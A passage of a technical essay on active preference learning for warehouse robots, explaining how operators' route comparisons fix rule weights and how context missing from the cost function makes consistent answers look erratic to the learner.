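# Learning preferences from people who judge by context the cost function leaves out

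## How a robot learns preferences from comparisons

Preference learning means estimating what a person wants from the choices they make. Roboticists use it when a robot could do a job in several acceptable ways and the best way depends on somebody's priorities. For example, those priorities might determine which kinds of ground a delivery robot may cross to save time, or whether a household robot should fold laundry fast or neatly. The person answers questions, often by choosing between two options, and a program called the learner searches for a description of the person's priorities that fits the answers. In *active* preference learning, the learner also chooses which question to ask next.

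The cost function usually has a fixed form. Its designer chooses beforehand which properties of an option can count, and the robot learns only how much weight to give each one. The people comparing the options may also take other facts into account, such as that it is Friday or that a crew is repainting an aisle that afternoon. The robot has to explain their answers using only the properties in its cost function, so it may conclude that a person keeps changing their mind.

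### A warehouse with negotiable rules

*Learning User Preferences in Robot Motion Planning through Interaction* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2018) considers a robot that carries material through a factory or warehouse. The user, whose preferences the robot has to learn, is a facility operator who draws rules on a map of the building: areas the robot should avoid, one-way roads, and zones with a speed limit.

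At first the robot obeys every rule, which can mean long detours. On one of the paper's maps, the route that follows every rule takes 62 seconds, while a route through a single area of avoidance takes 46. Some rules exist for safety and are not negotiable. For the others, the operator decides whether saving 16 seconds justifies a crossing. The robot asks this through a comparison, in which it shows both routes and the operator picks one.

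In *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020) built a screen for a user study that displays both routes on a map, with the duration of each and a list of the rules it breaks. Before the questions are over, the robot can already drive the best route the operator has approved so far, and the operator can answer further comparisons when convenient.

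### What a rule is worth in minutes

To get from these picks to a route it has never shown, the robot needs a model of how the operator judges routes. This model is the cost function. It gives every route $P$ a number, and the lower the number, the better the operator likes the route:

$$C(P) = \phi(P)\cdot w + t(P)$$

The last term, $t(P)$, is the travel time. The symbol $\phi(P)$ stands for a list of how many times the route breaks each rule, and $w$ stands for a list of weights, one for each rule. The dot means multiplying each count by its weight and adding up the results. The robot's map is a network of short stretches between junctions, so violations can be counted in stretches. For an area of avoidance, the count is the number of stretches the route takes inside the area. For a one-way road, it is the number the route takes in the wrong direction, and for a speed limit, it is the number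 the route takes at full speed.

Travel time and the counts are the features, which are the measured properties of an option that the model uses. A weight is the penalty the user places on one unit of a feature. The learner has to estimate the weights on the rules from the answers. The weight on travel time doesn't need to be estimated, because the 2018 paper expresses all the other weights in units of time. A weight of 2.5 minutes on an area means the operator will accept one crossing if it saves more than 2.5 minutes and refuse it if it saves less. Once the robot has the weights, finding the best route is an ordinary shortest-path problem, for which fast methods have existed for decades.

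Many other systems also use a weighted sum of features. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses one for a delivery robot that shows a person two routes and learns from the choice how much path length and different kinds of terrain matter. Its sum is a reward rather than a cost, so higher is better. In most such systems, the designer picks the features by hand. The warehouse robot takes its features from rules the operator drew on a map. This should make it harder to miss something important, but the map doesn't show the time or date, so the features can still leave those out.

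### Why the robot asks for choices

An operator could in principle enter the weights directly. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, consider this unintuitive because operators may have little sense of how their rules affect the robot's routes. Wilde (2020), in *Specifying User Preferences for Autonomous Robots through Interactive Learning*, adds that choosing weights may require considerable expertise and that, in industry, trained staff currently design such rules.

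The user study supports the point about feel. Its 31 participants each drew between 10 and 38 rules on the map of a simulated facility, then went through at most 20 comparisons. All but one accepted at least one alternative to the route that followed their own rules. Under the original rules, the robot's tasks took on average 1.81 times as long as they would have with no rules. After the comparisons, they took 1.55 times as long, an improvement of about 14%. Most participants came from a university's engineering faculty, so the exact numbers may not carry over to people who run warehouses, but the argument doesn't depend on them. The participants had drawn their rules without knowing how much time the rules would add, and a weight specifies how much time a rule is worth. If the experimenters had asked for a weight for each rule at that stage, the participants would probably have had to guess.

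A robot can also learn from demonstrations, but the operator then has to lay out whole routes by hand. Picking one of two finished routes is much easier, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes such pairwise questions as a "low-effort channel" for finding out what a person wants. Showing three or more routes at a time would yield more information per question but make each question harder to answer.

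Comparisons take little effort to answer, but the answers don't include reasons. Some participants in the study said they had rejected a route because it broke both a minor rule and a major one, though they would have been happy to let the robot break the minor one. The learner received only the rejection, and it would likewise receive no explanation if the reason lay outside the features altogether.

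### Three routes

The 2018 paper by Wilde, Kulić and Smith includes a graph with two areas of avoidance, A and B, and three routes from start to goal. The travel times on the graph have no unit, so this example treats them as minutes. It also assumes that the operator's true weights are 1 minute for crossing A and 2.5 minutes for crossing B.

| Route | Travel time | Crosses | Cost in general | Cost at A = 1, B = 2.5 |
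|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4 | A and B | 4 + A + B | 7.5 |
| Middle | 6 | A only | 6 + A | 7 |
| Long | 8 | neither | 8 | 8 |

(A and B each stand for both an area and the weight on crossing it.) The middle route is best for this operator. A robot that ignored the rules would choose the fastest route instead, and one that treated them as absolute would choose the route that avoids both areas.

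The robot has the operator's answers and the second-to-last column, with A and B unknown, but not the last column. Suppose it shows the direct and middle routes and the operator picks the middle one. If the answer fits the cost function, then 6 + A is at most 4 + A + B. Both routes cross A, so the A's cancel and B is at least 2, which means that staying out of B is worth at least two minutes to this operator. The comparison contains no information about A, so the robot would need another pair of routes to learn anything about it.

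Every comparison works like this. On a sheet of graph paper with A along the bottom and B up the side, each point is one possible pair of weights, and each answer draws a straight line across the sheet and points to the side on which the true weights should lie. Colour each point by the route that is cheapest there, and the sheet falls into three regions, whose borders are stretches of such lines:

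- The direct route is best where A + B is at most 4 and B is at most 2.
- The middle route is best where B is at least 2 and A is at most 2.
- The long route is best where A is at least 2 and A + B is at least 4.

The three regions meet where A and B are both 2, and all three routes cost 8 there. Elsewhere on the borders, two routes tie for best.

Each of these is an equivalence region, a set of weights that all make the same option best. An operator with weights 1 and 2.5 and an operator with weights 0.2 and 7 feel very differently about area B, but both want the middle route, so a robot that confuses the two will still drive correctly. The learner can therefore stop once it knows the region, and in practice it usually won't find the exact weights.

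Two answers can be enough to find the right route. Suppose the robot first shows the direct and the long route. The operator picks the direct one, at 7.5 against 8, so A + B is at most 4. The robot then shows the direct and the middle route, and the operator picks the middle one, at 7 against 7.5, so B is at least 2. Together, these bounds mean that A is at most 2, and every remaining pair of weights lies in the region of the middle route. The robot didn't need to compare middle with long, and the weights are still known only to lie between 2 and 4 for B and between 0 and 2 for A.

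The regions can differ a lot in size. The 2018 paper caps each weight at 8 in this example, because no crossing would be worthwhile at that weight. The possible weights then form a square of 64 units, of which the direct route's region covers 6, the middle route's 12 and the long route's 46. Because most of the square belongs to one route, a question can rule out a large part of it and still do little to settle which route is best. This is one reason the learner in the 2019 paper tracks regions rather than the remaining area. Listing every region is infeasible on a realistic map, so the learner uses a sample. The 2019 paper proves that even counting the regions is, in general, as hard as counting all the paths through a network.

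The reasoning so far assumed that the operator's two answers were reliable. Each was decided by a margin of only half a minute, so a modest change in how much crossing B matters to the operator on a given day would have reversed one of them.

### Circumstances that no feature records

Wilde and colleagues remark in the 2019 paper that a warehouse operator might have different preferences on different weekdays, or might want the robot to keep out of some region for a while. The cost function cannot express either wish, so, they write, "this user would appear erratic to the learner". Missing context means circumstances like these, which change the user's judgement but appear in no feature of the cost function.

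The operator in the remark may have good reasons for answering the same comparison differently on different days. The learner applies a single weight for area B every day of the week, but an operator may mind crossings of B less on a quiet Sunday. If that operator answers one way on Friday and the other way on Sunday, no single weight for B can fit both answers.

The paper uses the remark to argue that a learner will be more robust when the user has context in mind if it allows for answers that disagree with its cost function. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it. Its simulated users give wrong answers at random, either at a fixed rate or more often when the two routes are close in cost, and never because of context such as the weekday or a closed aisle.

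Training language models from human comparisons has the same structure. People say which of two responses is better, and developers fit a reward model, a program that scores responses, to those choices (*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, 2025). *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls the corresponding gap "hidden context", where people compare responses using information that the reward model does not receive.

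It is harder to say how often real users contradict the cost function. In the user study of Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 4 of the 31 participants gave answers that no set of weights could reconcile. The true number may be higher, because an answer can disagree with the user's true weights without conflicting with any other recorded answer. The count also doesn't show the cause, because a careless click and a well-founded exception look the same in the data. Differences between weekdays are an unlikely cause, since each session lasted about an hour. But the participants had read a description of the facility, with its busy pedestrian zones and break areas, and some may have judged a route by how close it came to people. The cost function counted that only where they had drawn a rule.

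## How missing context makes a consistent user look erratic

Suppose the warehouse operator answers every comparison exactly as their priorities require. Their answers will still sometimes contradict the cost function because it leaves out context, and a short calculation gives the rate.

### The accuracy of a user who makes no mistakes

Take any two routes and call the one with the lower modelled cost $i$ and the other one $j$. The modelled advantage of $i$ is $D = C(j) - C(i)$, which is positive because of how the labels were chosen. Let $z$ stand for the circumstances at the time of the question, and let $g(z)$ be the number of minutes that those circumstances add to the advantage of $i$. If they favour $j$ instead, $g(z)$ is negative. The operator picks $i$ when

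$$D + g(z) > 0$$

The learner can compute $D$ for any weights it is considering, but it has no record of $z$. An answer agrees with the cost function when the operator picks $i$, and the probability of this is

$$p = \mathbb{P}\big(g(z) > -D\big)$$

This $p$ is the user's accuracy, the probability that an answer agrees with the cost function at the user's true weights. For a user who makes no mistakes, it is the probability that the context doesn't outweigh the modelled advantage.

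Suppose the robot choosing among the three routes in the previous section asks the operator 65% of its questions on ordinary days, when the weights are 1 minute for area A and 2.5 for area B. It asks another 20% during the night shift, when B is empty and its weight is only 0.5. It asks the remaining 15% while a crew is working in A and the area is closed, represented by a weight of 10.

| Context | Share of questions | A | B | Direct | Middle | Long |
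|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 65% | 1 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7 | 8 |
| Night shift | 20% | 1 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 7 | 8 |
| A closed | 15% | 10 | 2.5 | 16.5 | 16 | 8 |

The operator wants the middle route on an ordinary day, the direct route at night and the long route during the closure. (The 10 is above the cap of 8 that the learner places on weights, but this makes no difference to the answers. With B at 2.5, any weight above 2 for A puts the three routes in the same order.)

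We can check each pair of routes against the ordinary-day weights, taking these as the true ones. The columns for the night shift and the closure contain $g(z)$, the change each makes to the first-named route's advantage.

| Comparison | D | Night shift | A closed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle over direct | 0.5 | −2 | 0 | 80% |
| Direct over long | 0.5 | +2 | −9 | 85% |
| Middle over long | 1 | 0 | −9 | 85% |

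The middle route normally has a half-minute advantage over the direct one, but at night it loses 2 minutes relative to the direct route, so the operator switches. The closure doesn't affect this pair, because both routes cross A. The operator therefore agrees with the cost function on ordinary days and during the closure, which together make up 80% of the time. In the other two comparisons, only the closure reverses the operator's choice, so the operator agrees with the cost function 85% of the time.

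A change of context can also go unnoticed. The direct route's advantage over the long one grows from 0.5 minutes during the day to 2.5 minutes during the night shift. The operator prefers the direct route more strongly at night but gives the same answer.

The operator's accuracy depends on the share of questions the robot asks at night, not the share of hours worked at night. If the robot asked about the middle and direct routes only at night, the operator would contradict the ordinary-day weights every time and have an accuracy of 0%. If it never asked at night, the accuracy would be 100%, and any mixture gives a value in between. Accuracy also depends on which weights count as the true ones. Measured against the night-shift weights, the same operator with the same shares has an accuracy of 20% on this pair of routes.

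Suppose a careless colleague of this operator always has weights of 1 and 2.5, but accidentally picks the wrong route in 20% of comparisons between middle and direct and in 15% of the others. If each question comes from a new occasion, drawn at random from the three contexts, the two operators give each answer with the same probability. A learner that has only the pairs and the answers could not tell them apart, however many questions it asked. It would need several answers from the same occasion or some information about the occasion, which the tests in a later section rely on.

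Carelessness and missing context can also occur together. If the operator with the changing circumstances also misclicks 5% of the time, the accuracy on middle against direct falls from 80% to 77%. The operator agrees with the cost function when the context doesn't change the answer and the click is right (0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76), and also when the context reverses the answer and a misclick reverses it again (0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01). A learner that correctly estimated 77% still could not determine from it how much of the remaining 23% was due to carelessness.

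In the 2019 paper on equivalence regions, Wilde and colleagues assume that accuracy is above one half for every pair of routes, so the cost function predicts the user better than a random guess. This is a mild assumption about careless people, since even someone who clicked at random would be right half the time. When the errors come from missing context, whether the assumption holds depends on how often each context occurs. It fails for the middle and direct routes once more than half of the questions are asked at night.

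The paper lets accuracy vary from pair to pair so that a user can be less reliable when two routes are similar. Similarity doesn't explain the percentages in this example. The middle and direct routes differ by half a minute, and so do the direct and long routes, but the user's accuracy is 80% on the first pair and 85% on the second. The accuracy for a pair depends on which areas only one of the routes crosses and how often something happens in those areas.

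### Randomness in the person or in the data

Economists and psychologists have studied choices of this kind for about a century, and their standard framework is random utility theory. In this theory, a person assigns each option a value, called its utility, and picks the option with the highest utility. The analyst can observe only part of what determines the utility and treats the rest as a random term. The learner in the warehouse is in the same position, since utility is cost with the sign reversed.

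Train, in *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, a textbook on such models, gives the general form of the calculation above. Everything that causes a choice $y$ is either an observed factor $x$ or an unobserved factor $\varepsilon$, and together they determine the choice completely, so that $y = h(x, \varepsilon)$. A probability comes in only because the analyst doesn't know $\varepsilon$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \mathbb{P}\big(\varepsilon \text{ such that } h(x,\varepsilon) = y\big)$$

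To compute the probability of the choice $y$, the analyst assigns a 1 to each value of $\varepsilon$ that would lead to that choice and a 0 to the rest, then averages these numbers, weighted by how likely each value is. For middle against direct, 0.65 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.15 × 1 gives the 80% again.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published an early model of inconsistent judgement in 1927. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, each specimen has a fixed position on a psychological scale, but the impression it makes varies around that position, with a spread that Thurstone called the discriminal dispersion. A judge names whichever of two specimens seems better at that moment, and may name the other on another occasion. Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure how far apart the specimens are on the scale. The proportion of judgements in favour of one gives the distance in units of the spread,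 so a proportion of 80% corresponds to 0.84 standard deviations.

In Thurstone's model, the variation lies in the judge's impressions. Economists later used the random term in random utility models to represent information the analyst lacks, while assuming that the chooser can tell which option is better. *Discrete Choice Methods and Their Applications to Short Term Travel Decisions*, by Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire, contrasts this interpretation with R. Duncan Luce's 1959 model, in which the utilities are fixed and the decision itself is probabilistic. In models like Luce's, even an analyst who knew everything about the person and the options could not predict the choice with certainty.

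Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire also give a list of four sources of this uncertainty, which Charles Manski drew up in 1977. They are easy to recognise in a warehouse:

- **Unobserved attributes of the options.** A crew is working in area A today, and the map doesn't show it.
- **Unobserved characteristics of the person,** also known as taste variation. The supervisor on duty minds crossings of B more than the others do.
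- **Measurement errors.** The travel time on the screen is half a minute too short.
- **Proxy variables,** which stand in for what really matters. The learner counts stretches inside an area, while the operator cares about how many people the robot disturbs there.

All four are gaps in the analyst's information rather than mistakes by the chooser. The theory therefore allowed for missing context long before roboticists began fitting cost functions to comparisons.

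The economist Daniel McFadden turned these ideas into a method for real data. He recalls in Access Magazine that he drew on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak, and that in 1971 he worked out how to apply the models to travel demand in Pittsburgh. He started from the premise that people's tastes differ. If each commuter always makes the choice that suits them best, an analyst can predict what share will take the bus without knowing each person's tastes.

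McFadden's models use the logit formula, and so does much of preference learning in robotics, where it is known as the Boltzmann or logistic model. This is a cost-dependent error model, in which answers against the cost function become rarer as the gap between two options grows. It is usually presented as a description of human error. But suppose that the operator makes no errors and that $g(z)$ follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one. Train's derivation for a yes-or-no choice then gives

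$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-D}}$$

so the accuracy is 62% at a gap of half a minute and 98% at a gap of 4 minutes. According to Train (2012), in *Logit*, a chapter of the textbook, Luce had originally derived the logit formula without any unobserved factors. He assumed that the relative probability of choosing one option over another doesn't depend on what else is on offer. The same formula can thus describe a person whose decisions are partly random and a person who decides perfectly but for reasons that the analyst cannot observe.

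Either interpretation can predict what share of future answers will favour the middle route, as long as the mix of circumstances stays the same. The difference matters when the robot has to choose a route. If the operator picked the direct route by mistake, the robot should ignore that answer and take the middle route. But if the operator picked it because B is empty at night, the direct route is the right one tonight.

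Missing context may not explain every inconsistent answer. Random utility theory assumes that the chooser discriminates perfectly, but Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire note that decision-making experiments often violate the assumptions of the underlying utility theory. When Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) introduce their user model in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, they say that users may consider features the model lacks or may be unsure when two paths are relatively similar. The model covers both cases with a single accuracy $p$.

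### What happens to the other weights

A learner that leaves out a relevant factor may also get the remaining weights wrong, depending on whether that factor is related to the features in the model.

*Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model* (Cramer, 2005) works through the case in which the omitted variable is unrelated to the included ones, following a 1985 derivation by Yatchew and Griliches. The simplest version uses a probit model, which adds a normally distributed noise term to the weighted sum of the features and predicts a choice from the sign of the total. Since only the sign matters, doubling every coefficient and the noise wouldn't change any choice. The data therefore can't determine the overall scale, so analysts fix it by setting the variance of the noise to 1.

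Now remove an independent, normally distributed factor whose contribution to the total has variance $s^2$. The factor still influences the choices, so its contribution becomes part of the noise, which now has variance $1 + s^2$. To bring this back to 1, the analyst has to divide everything by the new standard deviation, and each remaining coefficient shrinks:

$$\beta_{\text{fitted}} = \frac{\beta_{\text{full}}}{\sqrt{1 + s^2}}$$

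The coefficients shrink to 71% of their size if the missing factor has the same variance as the original noise, and to half if it has three times the variance. In ordinary linear regression, by contrast, leaving out an unrelated factor makes the estimates less precise but doesn't shift them.

The warehouse robot would still choose the same routes with the smaller coefficients, but its predictions of the operator's answers would be less certain. Suppose the full coefficients are 1 for a minute of travel time and 2.5 for a crossing of B. Omitting a factor with $s^2 = 3$ reduces them to 0.5 and 1.25, so a crossing is still worth 2.5 minutes. The warehouse cost function expresses every weight in minutes and depends only on such ratios, so the shrinkage only makes the operator seem less sensitive to differences in cost. It does make people harder to compare, because, as Cramer warns, estimates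 from samples with different amounts of unobserved variation are not directly comparable. An operator who had an eventful week may seem more indifferent than a colleague with the same priorities who had a quiet one.

Cramer also tested the result in a logit model, using simulated samples of 3,000 choices. Two features and the noise contributed equally to the total, so by the formula, removing one feature should reduce the other's coefficient to about 70% of its original value. When the removed feature was normally distributed, the coefficient fell to about 66% on average. When it was a yes-or-no feature, which is closer to an area being open or closed, the coefficient fell to about 60%. In both cases, the remaining feature's average effect on the probability of a choice hardly changed, which agrees with Wooldridge's earlier result for the probit model.

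A missing factor that is correlated with a feature causes a different problem. Suppose that every route through B passes a break area, that no other route does, and that the operator would accept one extra minute of travel to keep the robot away from people on their break. The break area is not in the cost function, so the learner can't separate this minute from the 2.5 minutes the operator would accept to avoid B itself. It will conclude that avoiding B is worth 3.5 minutes. The operator's answers will look consistent, because a weight of 3.5 explains all of them. More comparisons on the same map would make the learner more confident in the wrong weight, and the error would show only once the break area moved.

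In less extreme cases, the feature absorbs the part of the missing factor it predicts, and the rest becomes noise. The ratios between weights are then no longer reliable. Most of Train's textbook assumes that the observed factors are independent of the unobserved ones, and a separate chapter covers what to do when they aren't. Independence may be the less realistic assumption. *Dissecting the random component of utility* reviews empirical research suggesting that the random part of people's choices is unlikely to be independent of the modelled part, or to have the same variance across people, times and places.

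The timing of the questions can also create a correlation. The operator answers when convenient, which may be during the night shift. If the operator answers most comparisons involving B at night, the learner will get a low weight for B, even though the operator answered truthfully and most of the robot's trips may be during the day.

### A changed weight, a closed area and a different person

The night shift, the closure and a change of operator can all produce answers that contradict the cost function, but they affect different comparisons.

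The night shift changes a weight, because people work in B during the day and at night there is nobody to disturb. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) describes the same pattern with a kitchen robot. The robot can pass right over the stove when the stove is off, but has to keep a greater distance as it heats up. The person values safety over efficiency throughout, but distance from the stove matters more to safety when the stove is hot. According to the paper, context changes the importance of a feature, often gradually, without changing the underlying preference. In a weighted sum with fixed features, only the weight can change to reflect this.

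When B is empty, the weight on each crossing falls from 2.5 minutes to 0.5. This can reverse a comparison only if one route crosses B more often than the other and the ordinary gap between them is less than 2 minutes per extra crossing. Averaged over all the questions, the weight is 2.1 minutes, since 80% of them arrive when it is 2.5 and 20% when it is 0.5. This average is a reasonable summary, and with A's weight at 1 it still leads to the middle route.

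A closure acts as a temporary prohibition. No saving in travel time makes up for driving into a crew at work, so the closure can reverse any comparison in which the modelled favourite crosses A and the other route avoids it, however large the ordinary gap between them. An average weight can't represent this. If the closure is entered as 10, the average for A is 2.35, which is above 2 and would always send the robot along the long route, though the operator wants that route only 15% of the time. If the closure is entered as 100, the average is 15.85, but the operator's answers would be the same. The number stands for a refusal, so its size doesn't correspond to any amount the operator has in mind.

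When A is closed, the middle and direct routes both go through the closed area. The example assumes that an operator asked to choose between them will still pick the middle one, but a real operator might consider both unacceptable and click on either. If operators chose at random then, the accuracy for this pair would be 72.5% instead of 80%.

The context can also be the person who answers. For example, three operators with fixed preferences might share one account. One has weights of 1 and 2.5 and answers 65% of the questions, another has 1 and 0.5 and answers 20%, and the third has 10 and 2.5 and answers 15%. The learner receives the same mixture of answers as it did from the single operator with three contexts, and the accuracies are again 80%, 85% and 85%. This is McFadden's situation, in which tastes differ across a population instead of changing over time. The learner could predict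 each answer if it knew which operator was responding, but knowing the time of day would not help. The third operator's weight of 10 is now permanent, so area A is always off limits for that person.

The effect of context probably differs from person to person. Forsey-Smerek and her co-authors ran an in-person study in which 12 participants taught a robot how context should affect its behaviour, and what they taught it varied. The sample is small, but the result is plausible for a warehouse too. One operator may hardly mind the robot crossing B when it is empty, while another worries about the goods stored there and minds a crossing as much at midnight as at noon. A night-time weight learned from the first operator would then be wrong for the second.

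## What one context-driven answer does to a learner that trusts every answer

In the example with three routes, the robot needed only two answers to find the middle route because it took both at face value. Wilde, Kulić and Smith published an algorithm in 2018 that always does this. Its user model is deterministic, meaning it treats every answer as certainly consistent with the cost function. This kind of learner, which we can call a trusting learner, learns quickly, but a single answer that depends on missing context can leave it with the wrong route.

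### From answers to a route

Before asking anything, the learner plans the fastest route that breaks no rule. The travel time of that route becomes the cap on every weight. In the example, this is the long route, which gives the cap of 8 and starts out as the robot's current best. The learner then repeats four steps:

1. It picks weights that agree with every answer so far and that make a route best which the operator hasn't seen yet.
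2. It shows the operator that route next to the current best.
3. It turns the answer into an inequality on the weights.
4. It keeps the preferred route as the current best.

If the operator prefers route $i$ to route $j$, the inequality is

$$\big(\phi(P^i) - \phi(P^j)\big)\cdot w \le t(P^j) - t(P^i)$$

The left side is the extra penalty for the rules that $i$ breaks, and the right side is the time it saves. For middle over direct, the inequality gives the earlier bound that B is at least 2. (The paper also subtracts a tiny amount from the right side, so that a clear preference rules out a tie.)

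The weights that satisfy all the inequalities form the feasible set, and each new answer can only remove weights from it. The learner stops when every weight in the set makes the same route best. It only has to test the corners of the set, because the feasible set and the equivalence regions are convex, meaning that they contain the straight line between any two of their points. If all the corners lie in one equivalence region, so does the rest of the set. With many rules, there can be too many corners to check, so the authors limited the search to 50 steps in the simulations.

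Wilde and Kulić prove that the full procedure finds the operator's best route after a finite number of questions. When the operator rejects a route, all the weights that would make that route best are inconsistent with the answer, so the learner removes that route's whole equivalence region. There are finitely many routes, so eventually only one region is left. It must contain the true weights, because they are consistent with every answer and so are never removed. In the worst case, this takes as many questions as there are routes, but in one experiment with simulated users who had 4, 10 or 20 rules, the learner needed only five to eight.

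The true weights are guaranteed to stay in the set only if the operator always answers according to the cost function, with the same weights each time. One answer that breaks this assumption can remove them. The rest of the proof still holds, so the learner keeps removing regions, stops after finitely many questions and returns a route, but it may be the wrong one.

The 2018 paper acknowledges that real users may occasionally contradict their own choices, but its simulated users never did. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026), which also learns from pairwise comparisons, still assumes that the person answers without error and that the modeller records the answers correctly.

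### One answer during a closure

Suppose the robot asks its first question while a crew is working in area A, and shows the middle and long routes. (One of the paper's search methods moves between neighbouring corners of the feasible set. It starts where both weights are 8, and the middle route is best at the neighbouring corner where A is 0 and B is 8.) The operator picks the long route because the middle one goes through the closed area. The learner has no record of the closure, so it infers that 6 + A is more than 8, which means A is more than 2. The middle route is best only where A is at most 2, so the learner rules out that route's entire region, including the true weights of 1 and 2.5.

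Only the direct and long routes can still be best, so the learner has one question left. It asks on an ordinary day, when the direct route costs 7.5 and the long one costs 8, and the operator picks the direct one. This means A + B is less than 4. The remaining weights form a small triangle with corners at (2, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 2). The direct route is best everywhere in it, so the learner stops.

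The operator answered both questions truthfully, but the robot now takes a route that costs 7.5 on an ordinary day instead of one that costs 7. The operator had chosen the long route to keep the robot out of A during the closure. Because of that answer, the robot will drive through both A and B on every trip, even while the crew is at work.

Some weights fit both answers. Weights of 3 and 0.5, for example, give costs of 7.5 for the direct route, 8 for the long route and 9 for the middle route. If the operator compared the middle and direct routes on an ordinary day, they would pick the middle one, and no weights would fit all three answers. But the learner never offers that comparison, because it only proposes routes that are best for some weight in the feasible set, and it never restores weights it has ruled out.

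The same closure can also be harmless, depending on which routes the robot shows while it lasts.

| First question and answer | Second question and answer | Remaining weights | Final route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle or long, A closed: long | Direct or long: direct | A > 2, A + B < 4 | Direct |
| Direct or long, A closed: long | Middle or long: middle | A < 2, A + B > 4 | Middle |
| Direct or long: direct | Middle or direct, A closed: middle | B > 2, A + B < 4 | Middle |

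In the second row, the robot first asks about the direct and long routes, and the closure again makes the operator pick the long one. The learner infers that A + B is more than 4, which is false on an ordinary day, so it rules out the true weights here too. But 10 of the 12 units of the middle route's region remain, and the next answer leads the learner to them, so it finds the right route with the wrong weights. In the third row, the robot asks about two routes that both cross A while A is closed. The closure doesn't change the answer, so the true weights also remain.

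The first question also affects how often the learner ends with the middle route. Suppose each question comes from a new occasion, with the same shares as before: 65% ordinary days, 20% night shifts and 15% closures. The learner ends with the middle route 68% of the time if the first question compares the middle and long routes, and 81% of the time if it compares the direct and long routes. In both cases, two answers that fit the ordinary-day weights lead to the middle route (0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68). Starting with direct and long adds the cases in which a closure reverses the first answer and the second answer still leads to the middle route (0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.13).

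A learner can avoid this kind of failure by allowing for some false answers. According to *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, Bertsimas and O'Hair did this in 2013 with variables that can flip a limited number of past answers. If the learner in the first row had allowed one flip, the true weights would have remained, because they conflict only with the answer from the closure. Weights that favour each of the other two routes would also have remained, so the learner would have had to ask more questions. A doubting learner, which allows each answer to be inconsistent with the cost function, would also have kept the middle route as a possibility. The doubting learner that Wilde and colleagues proposed in 2019 becomes the trusting learner when its accuracy is set to 1.

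### Contradictions between tasks

As long as the robot has only one task, meaning one start and one goal, a trusting learner can't run into a contradiction. The feasible set always contains weights that make the current best route optimal, because the learner took those weights from the set when it proposed the route, and the operator has preferred that route in every comparison since. Whichever route wins the next comparison, its weights stay in the set.

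For their user study, Wilde and colleagues extended the algorithm to several tasks that share one feasible set. An answer about one task narrows the weights for all the others, which reduces the number of questions but can also spread an error. Suppose the learner has settled on the direct route after the closure, and the robot gets a second task where driving around A takes 1.5 minutes longer than driving through it. The operator, whose weight for A is 1, would let the robot drive through. But every remaining weight for A is above 2, so the learner sends the robot around A without asking.

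If the detour takes 5 minutes, the learner does ask. Every remaining weight for A is below 4 and favours the crossing, but the current best route for this task is still the one that breaks no rules. Suppose A is closed again that day and the operator picks the detour. This answer requires a weight of at least 5 for A, so no weights satisfy all three answers and the feasible set is empty.

Wilde and colleagues call an empty set of weights a sufficient but not a necessary condition for inaccurate feedback. If no weights fit all the answers, at least one answer must disagree with the linear cost function. They used this to identify the 4 participants with contradictory answers. But a false answer can also leave some weights in the set, as the one before the 1.5-minute detour did.

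### The study with 31 participants

Participants picked the alternative over the current best route in 44% of the comparisons. For 62% of the tasks they saw, they preferred at least one alternative to the route that followed their rules. The average ratio of task time with rules to task time without them fell from 1.81 to 1.55. The ratio fell most for participants whose rules had slowed the robot most, so its standard deviation also fell, from 0.43 to 0.22.

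The ratio measures how much faster the robot became, not whether the learner found the right weights. In the three-route example, the fastest route takes 4 minutes, so the ratio is 2 for the long route, 1.5 for the middle route and 1 for the direct route. By this measure, the learner that wrongly settled on the direct route did better than one that found the middle route. The researchers calculated the final routes from the highest weights in the feasible set, a cautious choice that keeps the robot closer to the original rules. This would not have helped in the example, where all the remaining weights favour the direct route. The participants' ratings don't show whether the weights were right either, since the average rating for how well they had specified the robot's behaviour stayed between 7.5 and 7.9 out of 10 before and after the learning.

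The study also can't show whether missing context caused the four contradictions. The researchers didn't vary the circumstances in the facility, so they had no answers from a closure or a night shift to compare with the rest. They asked participants for their reasoning after every third comparison, but the paper doesn't link any of those reasons to the contradictions. A misclick could also have caused them, as could a preference that isn't a weighted sum. For example, a participant might not mind one violation on a route but object strongly to a third, which a fixed weight per violation can't represent.

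Wilde and colleagues defend the trusting learner mainly because it learns quickly. They accept that its final result may not be the best one for the user, but stress that it shortened the robot's tasks for most participants within 20 questions. They think a probabilistic user model would be more robust but would usually need more questions in a comparable setting. The study did not run a second learner to test this, but it is plausible because a learner that rules out a region after one answer should finish sooner than one that waits for confirmation.

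Their argument is stronger for an hour-long session in a fixed scenario than for an operator who answers questions over several weeks. If each answer independently has a 95% chance of agreeing with the cost function, the chance that all 20 agree is 36%. Some false answers will be harmless, as in the second row of the table, but the guarantee of finding the best route no longer applies after the first false answer.

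## Updating on answers that may be wrong

A trusting learner can't recover from a false answer because it deletes all the weights inconsistent with that answer. Wilde and colleagues (2019) describe a learner that keeps all the weights and gives each equivalence region a belief, which is the probability that the user's true weights lie in that region. Each answer shifts belief towards the regions consistent with it, and if the answer was false, later answers can shift the belief back.

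### From an answer to a belief about routes

To update its beliefs, the learner needs to know how probable an answer would be if the true weights lay in a given region. Suppose the operator picks route $i$ over route $j$. As before, the answer draws a line across the possible weights and supports the side on which $i$ is cheaper. For a region $\Omega$, the paper sets the probability of the answer, called its likelihood, to

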